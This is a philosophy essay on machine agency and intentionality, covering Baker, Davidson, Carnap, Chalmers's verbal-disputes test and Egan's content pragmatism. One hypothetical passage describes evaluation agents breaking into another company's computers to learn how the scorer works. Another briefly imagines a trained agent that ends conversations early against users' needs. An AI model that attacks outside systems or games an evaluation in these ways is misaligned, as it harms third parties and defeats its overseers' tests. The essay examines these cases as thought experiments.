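Berkich points out that Baker needs a stronger third premise, that machines *necessarily* lack a first-person perspective, because she concludes that computers can't act, not merely that they don't act yet. He also limits the conclusion to original agency. This leaves open whether a machine could have derived agency, which would come from its designer as a word's meaning comes from speakers.

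Baker's second premise comes from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to think, with approval, "I shall do it." No description can replace the word "I" in that thought. In the Greek story, Oedipus demands that the killer of Laius be found, without knowing that he is the killer. He is thinking about himself, but he does not think "I must be found." Baker argued that no amount of third-person information about someone forces anyone to take the step to "that's me." Since computers only process information by rules, she concluded that they could never take that step.

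Berkich thinks it would be foolish to claim at present that robots are conscious. He argues instead that forming an intention takes less than Baker supposed. On Donald Davidson's account, a person acts with an intention if a suitable desire and belief cause the action in the right way. The account doesn't mention the thought "I shall do it." Davidson needs the words "in the right way" because people sometimes get what they intended only by luck. For example, Smith wants to go to London, England, and boards a plane that he believes will take him there. The plane is going to London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England.

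Baker could answer that Smith must still believe that *he himself* will reach London by boarding the plane. Berkich replies that Smith needs only a belief that is in fact about himself, which requires self-representation but not self-consciousness. Berkich imagines a caveman, Thog, who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and climbs a tree. If Thog had to stop and think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger," the tiger would probably catch him.

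Berkich needs a kind of self-representation that is directly connected to what the system does, because a belief can be about oneself without guiding one's actions in the right way. The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, and this belief was about himself, but it didn't make him look in his own trolley. It seems that a machine could have the kind of self-representation Berkich needs. A robot's map may have a marker for its own position that moves whenever its wheels turn, and the robot may steer only by that marker.

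Baker later moved in a similar direction, distinguishing a rudimentary first-person perspective, which infants and animals have, from the robust kind found only in persons. A dog that wants a bone and knows where it is buried will dig there. It reasons from its own point of view without a concept of itself, and Baker counted this as minimal agency. On this view, an agent need not be able to think "I". She also denied that being made for a purpose makes a thing less real than a natural object. Still, she might not have called a program an agent, since dogs presumably have experiences and programs may not.

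### Goals that come from training

Even if a program could form intentions, its goals might all belong to other people. The programmer of a hand-written chess program, for example, chose winning as its aim. Trained systems are a less clear case. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that led to them, meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency because they interact with an environment and what they do depends on what has served a goal before. He thinks systems that also use a model of the environment to look ahead can act for reasons.

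Leonard Dung, also a philosopher, describes a system's agency along five dimensions rather than drawing a single dividing line. They are how far the system pursues goals, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it plans and whether it acts for reasons. A thermostat scores low on nearly all of them. A chess program plans well but can affect little beyond the board, while an agent with email and a telephone can affect much more.

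Although engineers choose the rewards, a system doesn't necessarily learn the goal they had in mind. If the calendar agent's successful conversations in training were usually short, it might learn to end conversations quickly, even when the user still needs something. Nobody wanted or chose that goal, so it would be hard to say whose it was if it wasn't the agent's.

Barandiaran and colleagues are looking for goals that matter to the agent, which is different from goals that nobody else chose. It also seems that a goal can be an agent's own even if someone else chose it. A woman whose parents raised her to be kind got that goal from them, but it is still hers. If other people can give her a goal that becomes her own, then the fact that trainers gave a program its goal is not enough to show that the goal isn't the program's own.

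### An aim that nobody assigned

Suppose a developer runs a group of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and the agents break into another company's computers. The evaluation's answers are stored there, but the agents leave them alone and collect information about how the scorer works. Nobody gave them the aim of understanding the scorer.

Such a case would count against the idea that a machine's actions only extend its designers' intentions, since the developer did not intend its agents to attack another company. A defender of that idea can say that a car with failed brakes also does things its makers never intended. But it would be natural to explain the agents' attack by a motive, and nobody needs a motive to explain why the car rolls downhill.

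On Butlin's account, the agents may well be acting for reasons, if they pursue the information because of what they expect it to do for them. On Dung's account, the attack is evidence that they can plan and affect the world. Neither account implies that understanding the scorer is a goal in its own right. Nobody asked for the attack, but the agents' task is to do well in the evaluation, and finding out how the scorer works could help them do that.

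Researchers could check the motive with an experiment based on Kenton and colleagues' test. They would repeat the evaluation in a sealed simulation and tell some of the agents in advance exactly how the scorer works. If those agents leave the simulated company alone while the others attack it, the original agents probably attacked the real company to learn about the scorer. If the informed agents also attack, the original agents had some other motive, or their behavior shouldn't be explained by a motive at all.

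## Is the question a pseudo-problem?

Suppose the researchers run that experiment, and the informed agents leave the simulated company alone. One researcher concludes that the original agents wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Her colleague accepts every result but says the agents only behaved as if they wanted to, because nothing in them was really about a scorer. Neither has an obvious way to persuade the other.

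Some philosophers call the question of whether software agents have beliefs a pseudo-problem. They think there is nothing left to find out, because the question itself is flawed and neither "yes" nor "no" is a correct answer. Eliminativists, by contrast, answer "no", since they say that nothing has beliefs. People have given several reasons for calling the question a pseudo-problem, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

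### No possible evidence

In *The Meaning Criterion*, part of his *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* (1928), Carnap holds that a statement has meaning only if we can at least conceive of an experience that would support it or its denial. This requirement is lenient. We can imagine seeing a shade of red that causes terror, so it is meaningful to say that such a shade exists, even though nobody knows how to find one. Although "This rock is sad" is grammatical, it fails the requirement, and Carnap considers it as meaningless as "Berlin horse blue".

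Carnap imagines two geographers, a realist and an idealist, who investigate whether a mountain in Africa exists or is only a legend. They will agree about whether it is there, and about its position, shape and height. They disagree only when the realist adds that the mountain is real and the idealist replies that only their perceptions are. Neither can suggest an experiment to settle this, so Carnap concludes that neither claim is meaningful. Similarly, a follower of Searle and a follower of Dennett might repair a chess program that keeps losing its bishops. They would find the same faulty line of code but still disagree about whether the program had ever really been thinking about bishops.

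But Carnap's criterion allows some statements about minds. He says we can translate "A is joyful" into a statement about A's expressions, actions and words, including how A would react in various conditions. He denies only that "joyful" adds any fact beyond these. If we translate statements about the language-model agent in the same way, "the agent believes that Thursday is taken" is a meaningful statement about what it does and would do, and it may well be true.

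Carnap also allows us to introduce a new concept by stating when to call a sentence true. "Jupiter is going to rumble here at noon" has a meaning if we agree to call it true when there is thunder here at noon. Engineers could likewise agree to say that an agent's state is about a scheduling clash if removing the state makes the agent treat the day as free. Removing the state would then provide evidence for or against the claim. A critic might object that the engineers have given "about" a new meaning, but that objection concerns their use of the word, not a lack of evidence.

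### Do submarines swim?

The British mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". If the answer depended on how people commonly use "machine" and "think", he argued, an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd. As Müller explains, Turing instead asked whether a machine could pass for a human being in a typed conversation. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This prediction was about how people would talk, so it could come true without anyone discovering anything new about machines.

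Noam Chomsky has compared the question to asking whether submarines swim, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra did in 1984. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, which is a fact about usage rather than something engineers discovered by studying the machines. We know how a submarine moves through water, so we only have to decide whether to call it swimming.

The comparison holds only if we know as much about the program as we do about the submarine. We roughly do for a hand-written chess program, but we didn't for the Claude model that answered the question about webs. Until researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", nobody knew whether the model had identified the animal first or had only associated webs with the number eight. People who disagreed about whether the model was "thinking of a spider" could have expected different results from the experiment.

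The AI researcher Murray Shanahan comes close to Turing's position in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He warns against saying that language models "know" or "believe" things as freely as we say it of people, but suggests that we may have to live with such systems for a long time before we learn how best to talk about them. Cappelen and Dever see no need to wait, since they think a model's behaviour already shows that it knows things in the ordinary sense.

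### Words for living things

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that we say that something sees, hears or is conscious only if it is a living human being or behaves like one. He asked his readers to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, then to look at a wriggling fly. We can't see how the idea of pain could apply to the stone, but we have no such difficulty with the fly. On this view, the word "pain" doesn't apply to stones because we learned to use it for creatures that cry out and pull away, not because we examined stones and found that they lack pain.

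Wittgenstein also denied that "a machine cannot think" is an empirical claim. He said that we attribute thinking only to human beings and things like them. His remark does not clearly exclude language-model agents, which answer questions, correct themselves and apologise, but never eat or flinch. To apply it, we would have to decide which similarities matter.

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle objected to a different mistake. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he described a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor has made what Ryle called a category mistake, because the university is not one more building. Ryle thought philosophers make the same mistake when they look for a mind hidden behind what a person does and is ready to do. Someone who believes the ice is thin is ready, among other things, to skate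 warily and warn other people.

Ryle's argument does not count against programs in particular. If believing consists in being ready to do certain things, an agent ready to do enough of them has beliefs. Block's table of stored replies is as much a problem for this view as for Dennett's.

The philosopher Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Max Bennett apply Wittgenstein's remark to neuroscience in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They argue that it makes no sense to say that a brain believes or decides something, because these words apply to whole animals. They call this confusion of parts with wholes the mereological fallacy. By their standard, it also makes no sense to say that one layer of a network believes that Thursday is taken.

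Scientists often extend a word successfully by specifying which parts of its old meaning they keep. Physicists say that an electric current flows, for example, but not that it is a liquid. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly list four conditions for counting something in a language model as a belief. Hacker's warning is still useful for anyone who then assumes that the model has everything else that accompanies human belief, such as embarrassment at being shown to be wrong.

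### No clear idea of matter

When we ask whether a purely material thing can be about anything, we assume that we know what "material" means. Chomsky thinks that nobody has known this since Newton. Seventeenth-century followers of Descartes defined matter as something that takes up space and moves other things only by touching them. But Newton's gravity acts between bodies that do not touch. Since then, according to Chomsky, we have counted as physical whatever our best theories of the world need. We therefore have no fixed idea of the material to contrast with the mind.

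This makes it unclear what a naturalist about intentionality is claiming, since a future physics might include aboutness itself. Chalmers describes a similar split over physicalism in *Verbal Disputes*. Some philosophers define it as the view that the properties in a completed physics fix everything else, and others add that those properties must not be mental. A naturalist can avoid Chomsky's objection by claiming that non-mental facts about causes, structure and history fix what a state is about. We can then compare a chess program with Ava without defining matter.

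The American philosopher Richard Rorty thought the problem arose because we have two vocabularies. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), he imagined people on a distant planet who learned about nerves so early in their history that they talk about nerves where we talk about feelings. When a child reaches for a hot stove, its mother warns that the child will stimulate its C-fibres, the nerve fibres that are active when we are in pain. Philosophers from Earth can't find a way to tell whether these people have sensations or only active nerves, and Rorty thought the answer didn't matter. He also thought that if we can't translate talk of beliefs into talk of nerves, this shows only that the two vocabularies serve different purposes. Engineers could likewise describe the calendar agent by its vectors or by what it knew about Thursday.

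But talk of beliefs helps us predict what the agent will do, and it doesn't help at all with a stone. Rorty could accept this, but we would still want to know what about the agent makes such talk useful.

### Many designs

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman rejected the yes-or-no question for another reason. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), he argued that the possible designs for a system differ in many separate ways, some of them abrupt, so there is neither a single boundary between things with minds and things without nor a smooth scale from one to the other.

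A thermostat responds to the temperature but can't compare two plans. A chess program compares thousands of plans but can't abandon the goal of winning. The calendar agent can give up one task for another, and it may or may not be able to notice that it has misunderstood what its user wants. Each of these abilities depends on particular machinery, and we can ask which systems have that machinery.

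On Sloman's view, asking whether the agent has a mind combines too many questions, though this doesn't make them meaningless. Searle would reply that all such agents lack original intentionality, however much their designs differ. Sloman's view therefore needs an argument that no such single property exists.

### Would any fact settle it?

We can put the strongest version of the charge in two premises and a conclusion:

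1. Two people could agree on every physical and behavioural fact about a program, make no mistake in their reasoning, and still disagree about whether its states are about anything.
2. A question that no fact would settle is not a genuine question.
3. Therefore, whether the program's states are about anything is not a genuine question.

The first premise has to exclude mistakes, because two people can agree on every figure in a column and still disagree about the total if one of them adds wrongly. If Millikan's theory is right, someone who denies that the agent's state is about anything might be making this sort of mistake, because facts about the agent's training could settle what the state is about. The relevant facts have to include the program's past, since the language model that appeared on a blank disk by accident matches the trained one in every present respect.

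A defender of the first premise can ask what fact shows that Millikan's theory is the right one. Millikan and Fodor could agree about everything the accidental model does and how it came to exist, yet their theories imply different conclusions about it. Egan's argument in *Content is pragmatic* also supports the defender. She argues that even Shea's theory needs practical considerations to arrive at one definite content.

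Millikan says she is describing what meaning is, not analysing our concept of it. Chemists could say something similar about water, but they had evidence, because water's composition explained how it boils and reacts. We might support a theory of content in the same way if content, as the theory defines it, explained why systems succeed and fail. Chalmers thinks Millikan's claim would be stronger if it were only about this explanatory role. It would then not matter whether the accidental model's words "really" meant anything. So the first premise is plausible for bizarre cases like the accidental model, but nobody has shown that it is true of an ordinary trained agent.

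The second premise appears to fail its own test, because it is hard to think of a fact that would settle whether it is true. *Elimination of Metaphysics*, a critical discussion of logical positivism (Carnap's movement), warns that the principles positivists used against metaphysics have "rather catastrophic" consequences for positivism itself. Carnap could answer that his criterion is a rule to adopt and not a statement about the world. In 1928 he defended it partly on practical grounds, saying that every empirical science already follows it and that without it we could not keep nonsense out. But if it is only a rule, someone who wants to ask about programs can decline to adopt it.

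If the premise makes the question meaningless for programs, it also makes it meaningless for people. Two people could agree on every physical fact about Ava and still disagree about whether her thoughts are about rain. Carnap accepted a similar result, holding that it is meaningless to ask whether other people have consciousness over and above their observable reactions. But anyone who is sure that her own thoughts are about things, and thinks it makes sense to wonder about other people's, has a good reason to reject the premise.

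### Banning the word

A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does he go round the squirrel? The American philosopher William James answered that he does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it. He doesn't if the phrase means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once we distinguish these meanings, there is nothing left to argue about.

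Chalmers calls a dispute like this verbal, because it arises entirely from a disagreement about what an expression means. His test for this does not require defining the word. We ban the word and its close synonyms, then ask the two sides to state some part of their original dispute that they still disagree about. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal. Someone who insists that Pluto is a planet probably agrees with astronomers about its size, its orbit and everything else about it. The same sentence may be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real dispute between another.

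To apply the test to programs, we have to ban the words "intentionality", "about", "means", "represents", "believes" and "knows". People can still ask the questions in the following table without them.

| Question | Hand-written chess program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does one internal state guide many different responses? | Yes, the stored board does | Some states probably do, but researchers have tested few of them |
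| Why does the system have that state? | A programmer put it there | Training produced it, but people disagree about what training selected for |
| Will the system cope if its circumstances change? | Only within the rules in its memory | Often nobody knows until someone tries |
| Does it have experiences? | Almost everyone says no | Disputed |

A follower of Searle and a follower of Dennett could agree on everything in the chess program's column. To see what remains of their dispute, they could replace "about" with two new terms, a technique Chalmers calls the subscript gambit. A state is about₁ bishops if we can predict the program's moves by treating it as a player who knows where the bishops are. It is about₂ bishops if it concerns them in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's use or interpretation. They agree that the program's states are about₁ bishops but not about₂ bishops, so their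 argument over the chess program is largely verbal.

But they still disagree about Ava. Searle's follower says her thoughts are about₂ rain, while Dennett's follower doubts that anything is about₂ anything. This disagreement is hard to express in more basic words, since "concerns" is just another word for "is about". Chalmers's test allows for such cases. If two people agree on everything else about an action but not on whether it is right, they may have no other moral words for their dispute, but that doesn't show it is verbal. He calls such basic concepts "bedrock". His candidates include moral obligation and consciousness, and he notes that some philosophers would add intentional states. He admits there is no foolproof way to tell which concepts are bedrock.

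A naturalist can also treat aboutness as a bedrock concept, because a concept can be basic to our thinking even if what it refers to depends on something else. But if aboutness is bedrock, we can't use the test to dismiss the question about programs. We are still left with a dispute over whether we can explain aboutness in other words, which naturalists have been trying to do for decades.

Much more of the dispute over the language-model agent remains after the ban. One researcher might expect the agent to look for another day if an email mentions that the dentist will be away on Thursday. Another might expect it to react only to calendar entries. They can test who is right without using the banned words. A third researcher may deny that the agent knows anything because she thinks it has no experiences. If consciousness is a bedrock concept, her disagreement with the others is not verbal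 either. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers says he considers more philosophical disputes substantive than Carnap did. The dispute over the agent seems at least partly substantive.

Chalmers recommends listing the roles we want beliefs to play and finding out which states can play them, instead of asking what belief is. In the agent, one state might guide answers to several questions, another might persist despite misleading advice, and a third might produce accurate reports of what the agent is doing. In people, one belief often does all three. If different states do them in the agent, which one we call a belief matters less than remembering that it doesn't also play the other roles.

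How we use words can still have serious consequences, in court and elsewhere. A company that says its chatbot "understands" symptoms may lead patients to trust it as they would a doctor. In such cases, some ways of using the word are better than others, and we can argue about which is best.

### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan takes a position between accepting the question as it stands and dismissing it. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises her 2025 book in three claims. The first is that treating an inner state as a representation does not require a special relation between the state and what it represents. The second is that the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. The third is that we always attribute content for some practical purpose, as a "gloss", her term for an informal description of something that is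 not itself intentional.

Suppose a group of nerve cells adds numbers. We can pair its states with numbers so that whenever the inputs correspond to 2 and 3, the output corresponds to 5. This pairing describes how the cells affect one another and also lets us say that their states represent numbers. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, explains that Egan calls this "mathematical content" and considers it essential to a computational description, but treats content about the outside world as only a gloss.

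Egan's view fits the farmer's and the museum's counters well. Both add one when something breaks the beam, and "sheep" and "visitors" are glosses. A complete theory would also say what usually breaks each beam, which would explain why each counter is useful where it is. Egan thinks that we then don't need a further relation of aboutness. She says that a scientist may describe the frog's inner state as meaning fly, food or small dark moving thing, depending on what the scientist wants to explain.

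Egan is writing about minds, but we can extend the view to the language-model agent. Engineers could describe how its vectors change and which of them occur when appointments clash. If they add that those vectors represent a clash, they can call some of the agent's runs mistakes. On Egan's view, neuroscientists do the same thing when they describe a brain state as representing a clash. We couldn't then say that Ava has real intentionality and the agent only a gloss, so any important difference between them would lie in how they work and how they are connected to their surroundings.

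Orlandi objects that a toad's nerve cells do represent something, even though we may be unable to say exactly what. An aneroid barometer, which responds to air pressure, can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, but what it measures depends on where it is and how it works, not just on what we want to explain. Orlandi also asks why saying that someone believes it is raining picks out the state that makes her take an umbrella and not the one that makes her laugh. A realist can answer that the state really represents rain. Egan can point to the regular connection between the state and rain, but her opponents may say that this connection is part of what they mean by representation, and to that extent the disagreement looks verbal.

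Egan compares content to a temperature scale. Just as 212 degrees Fahrenheit and 100 degrees Celsius are the same temperature, she thinks different contents can pick out the same inner state in two physically identical people who live in different surroundings. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* considers a case in which one person's lakes and rivers contain water and the other's contain a different liquid that looks the same. It objects that the two numbers name one temperature, while the two people's thoughts are about different liquids. The counters raise the same difficulty. "Forty sheep" and "forty visitors" may describe the same stored number, but someone who mixed them up would be wrong about what was counted.

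Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that scientists can't find the inner states that Egan accepts as real without first assigning content to them. Neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with something they take it to represent, then revise their idea of both as they learn more. The researchers who built truth probes for language models also began by labelling sentences as true or false. Egan answered a similar objection from a reader by saying that scientists begin by describing an ability in intentional terms, but it doesn't follow that their finished explanation has to use such terms. This seems right as far as it goes, since a map can help people find a wreck without being part of it. Mace and Roskies accept that a finished theory might be able to leave content out, but they think an account of the science has to include how scientists work.

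A harder problem is that a scientist's aims are themselves about something, as Neander pointed out. She doubted that a view like Egan's was a real alternative to dualism, eliminativism and naturalism. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, argues that the versions of this view he examines either misdescribe scientific practice or turn into realism or eliminativism. If a chess program's content is a gloss that engineers supply, their own thoughts presumably have content only as a gloss too. Egan can reply that supplying a gloss is just another brain process, which can happen whether or not anyone describes it. But then things would be about something only under some description, and it is hard to say what makes the description itself about the program.
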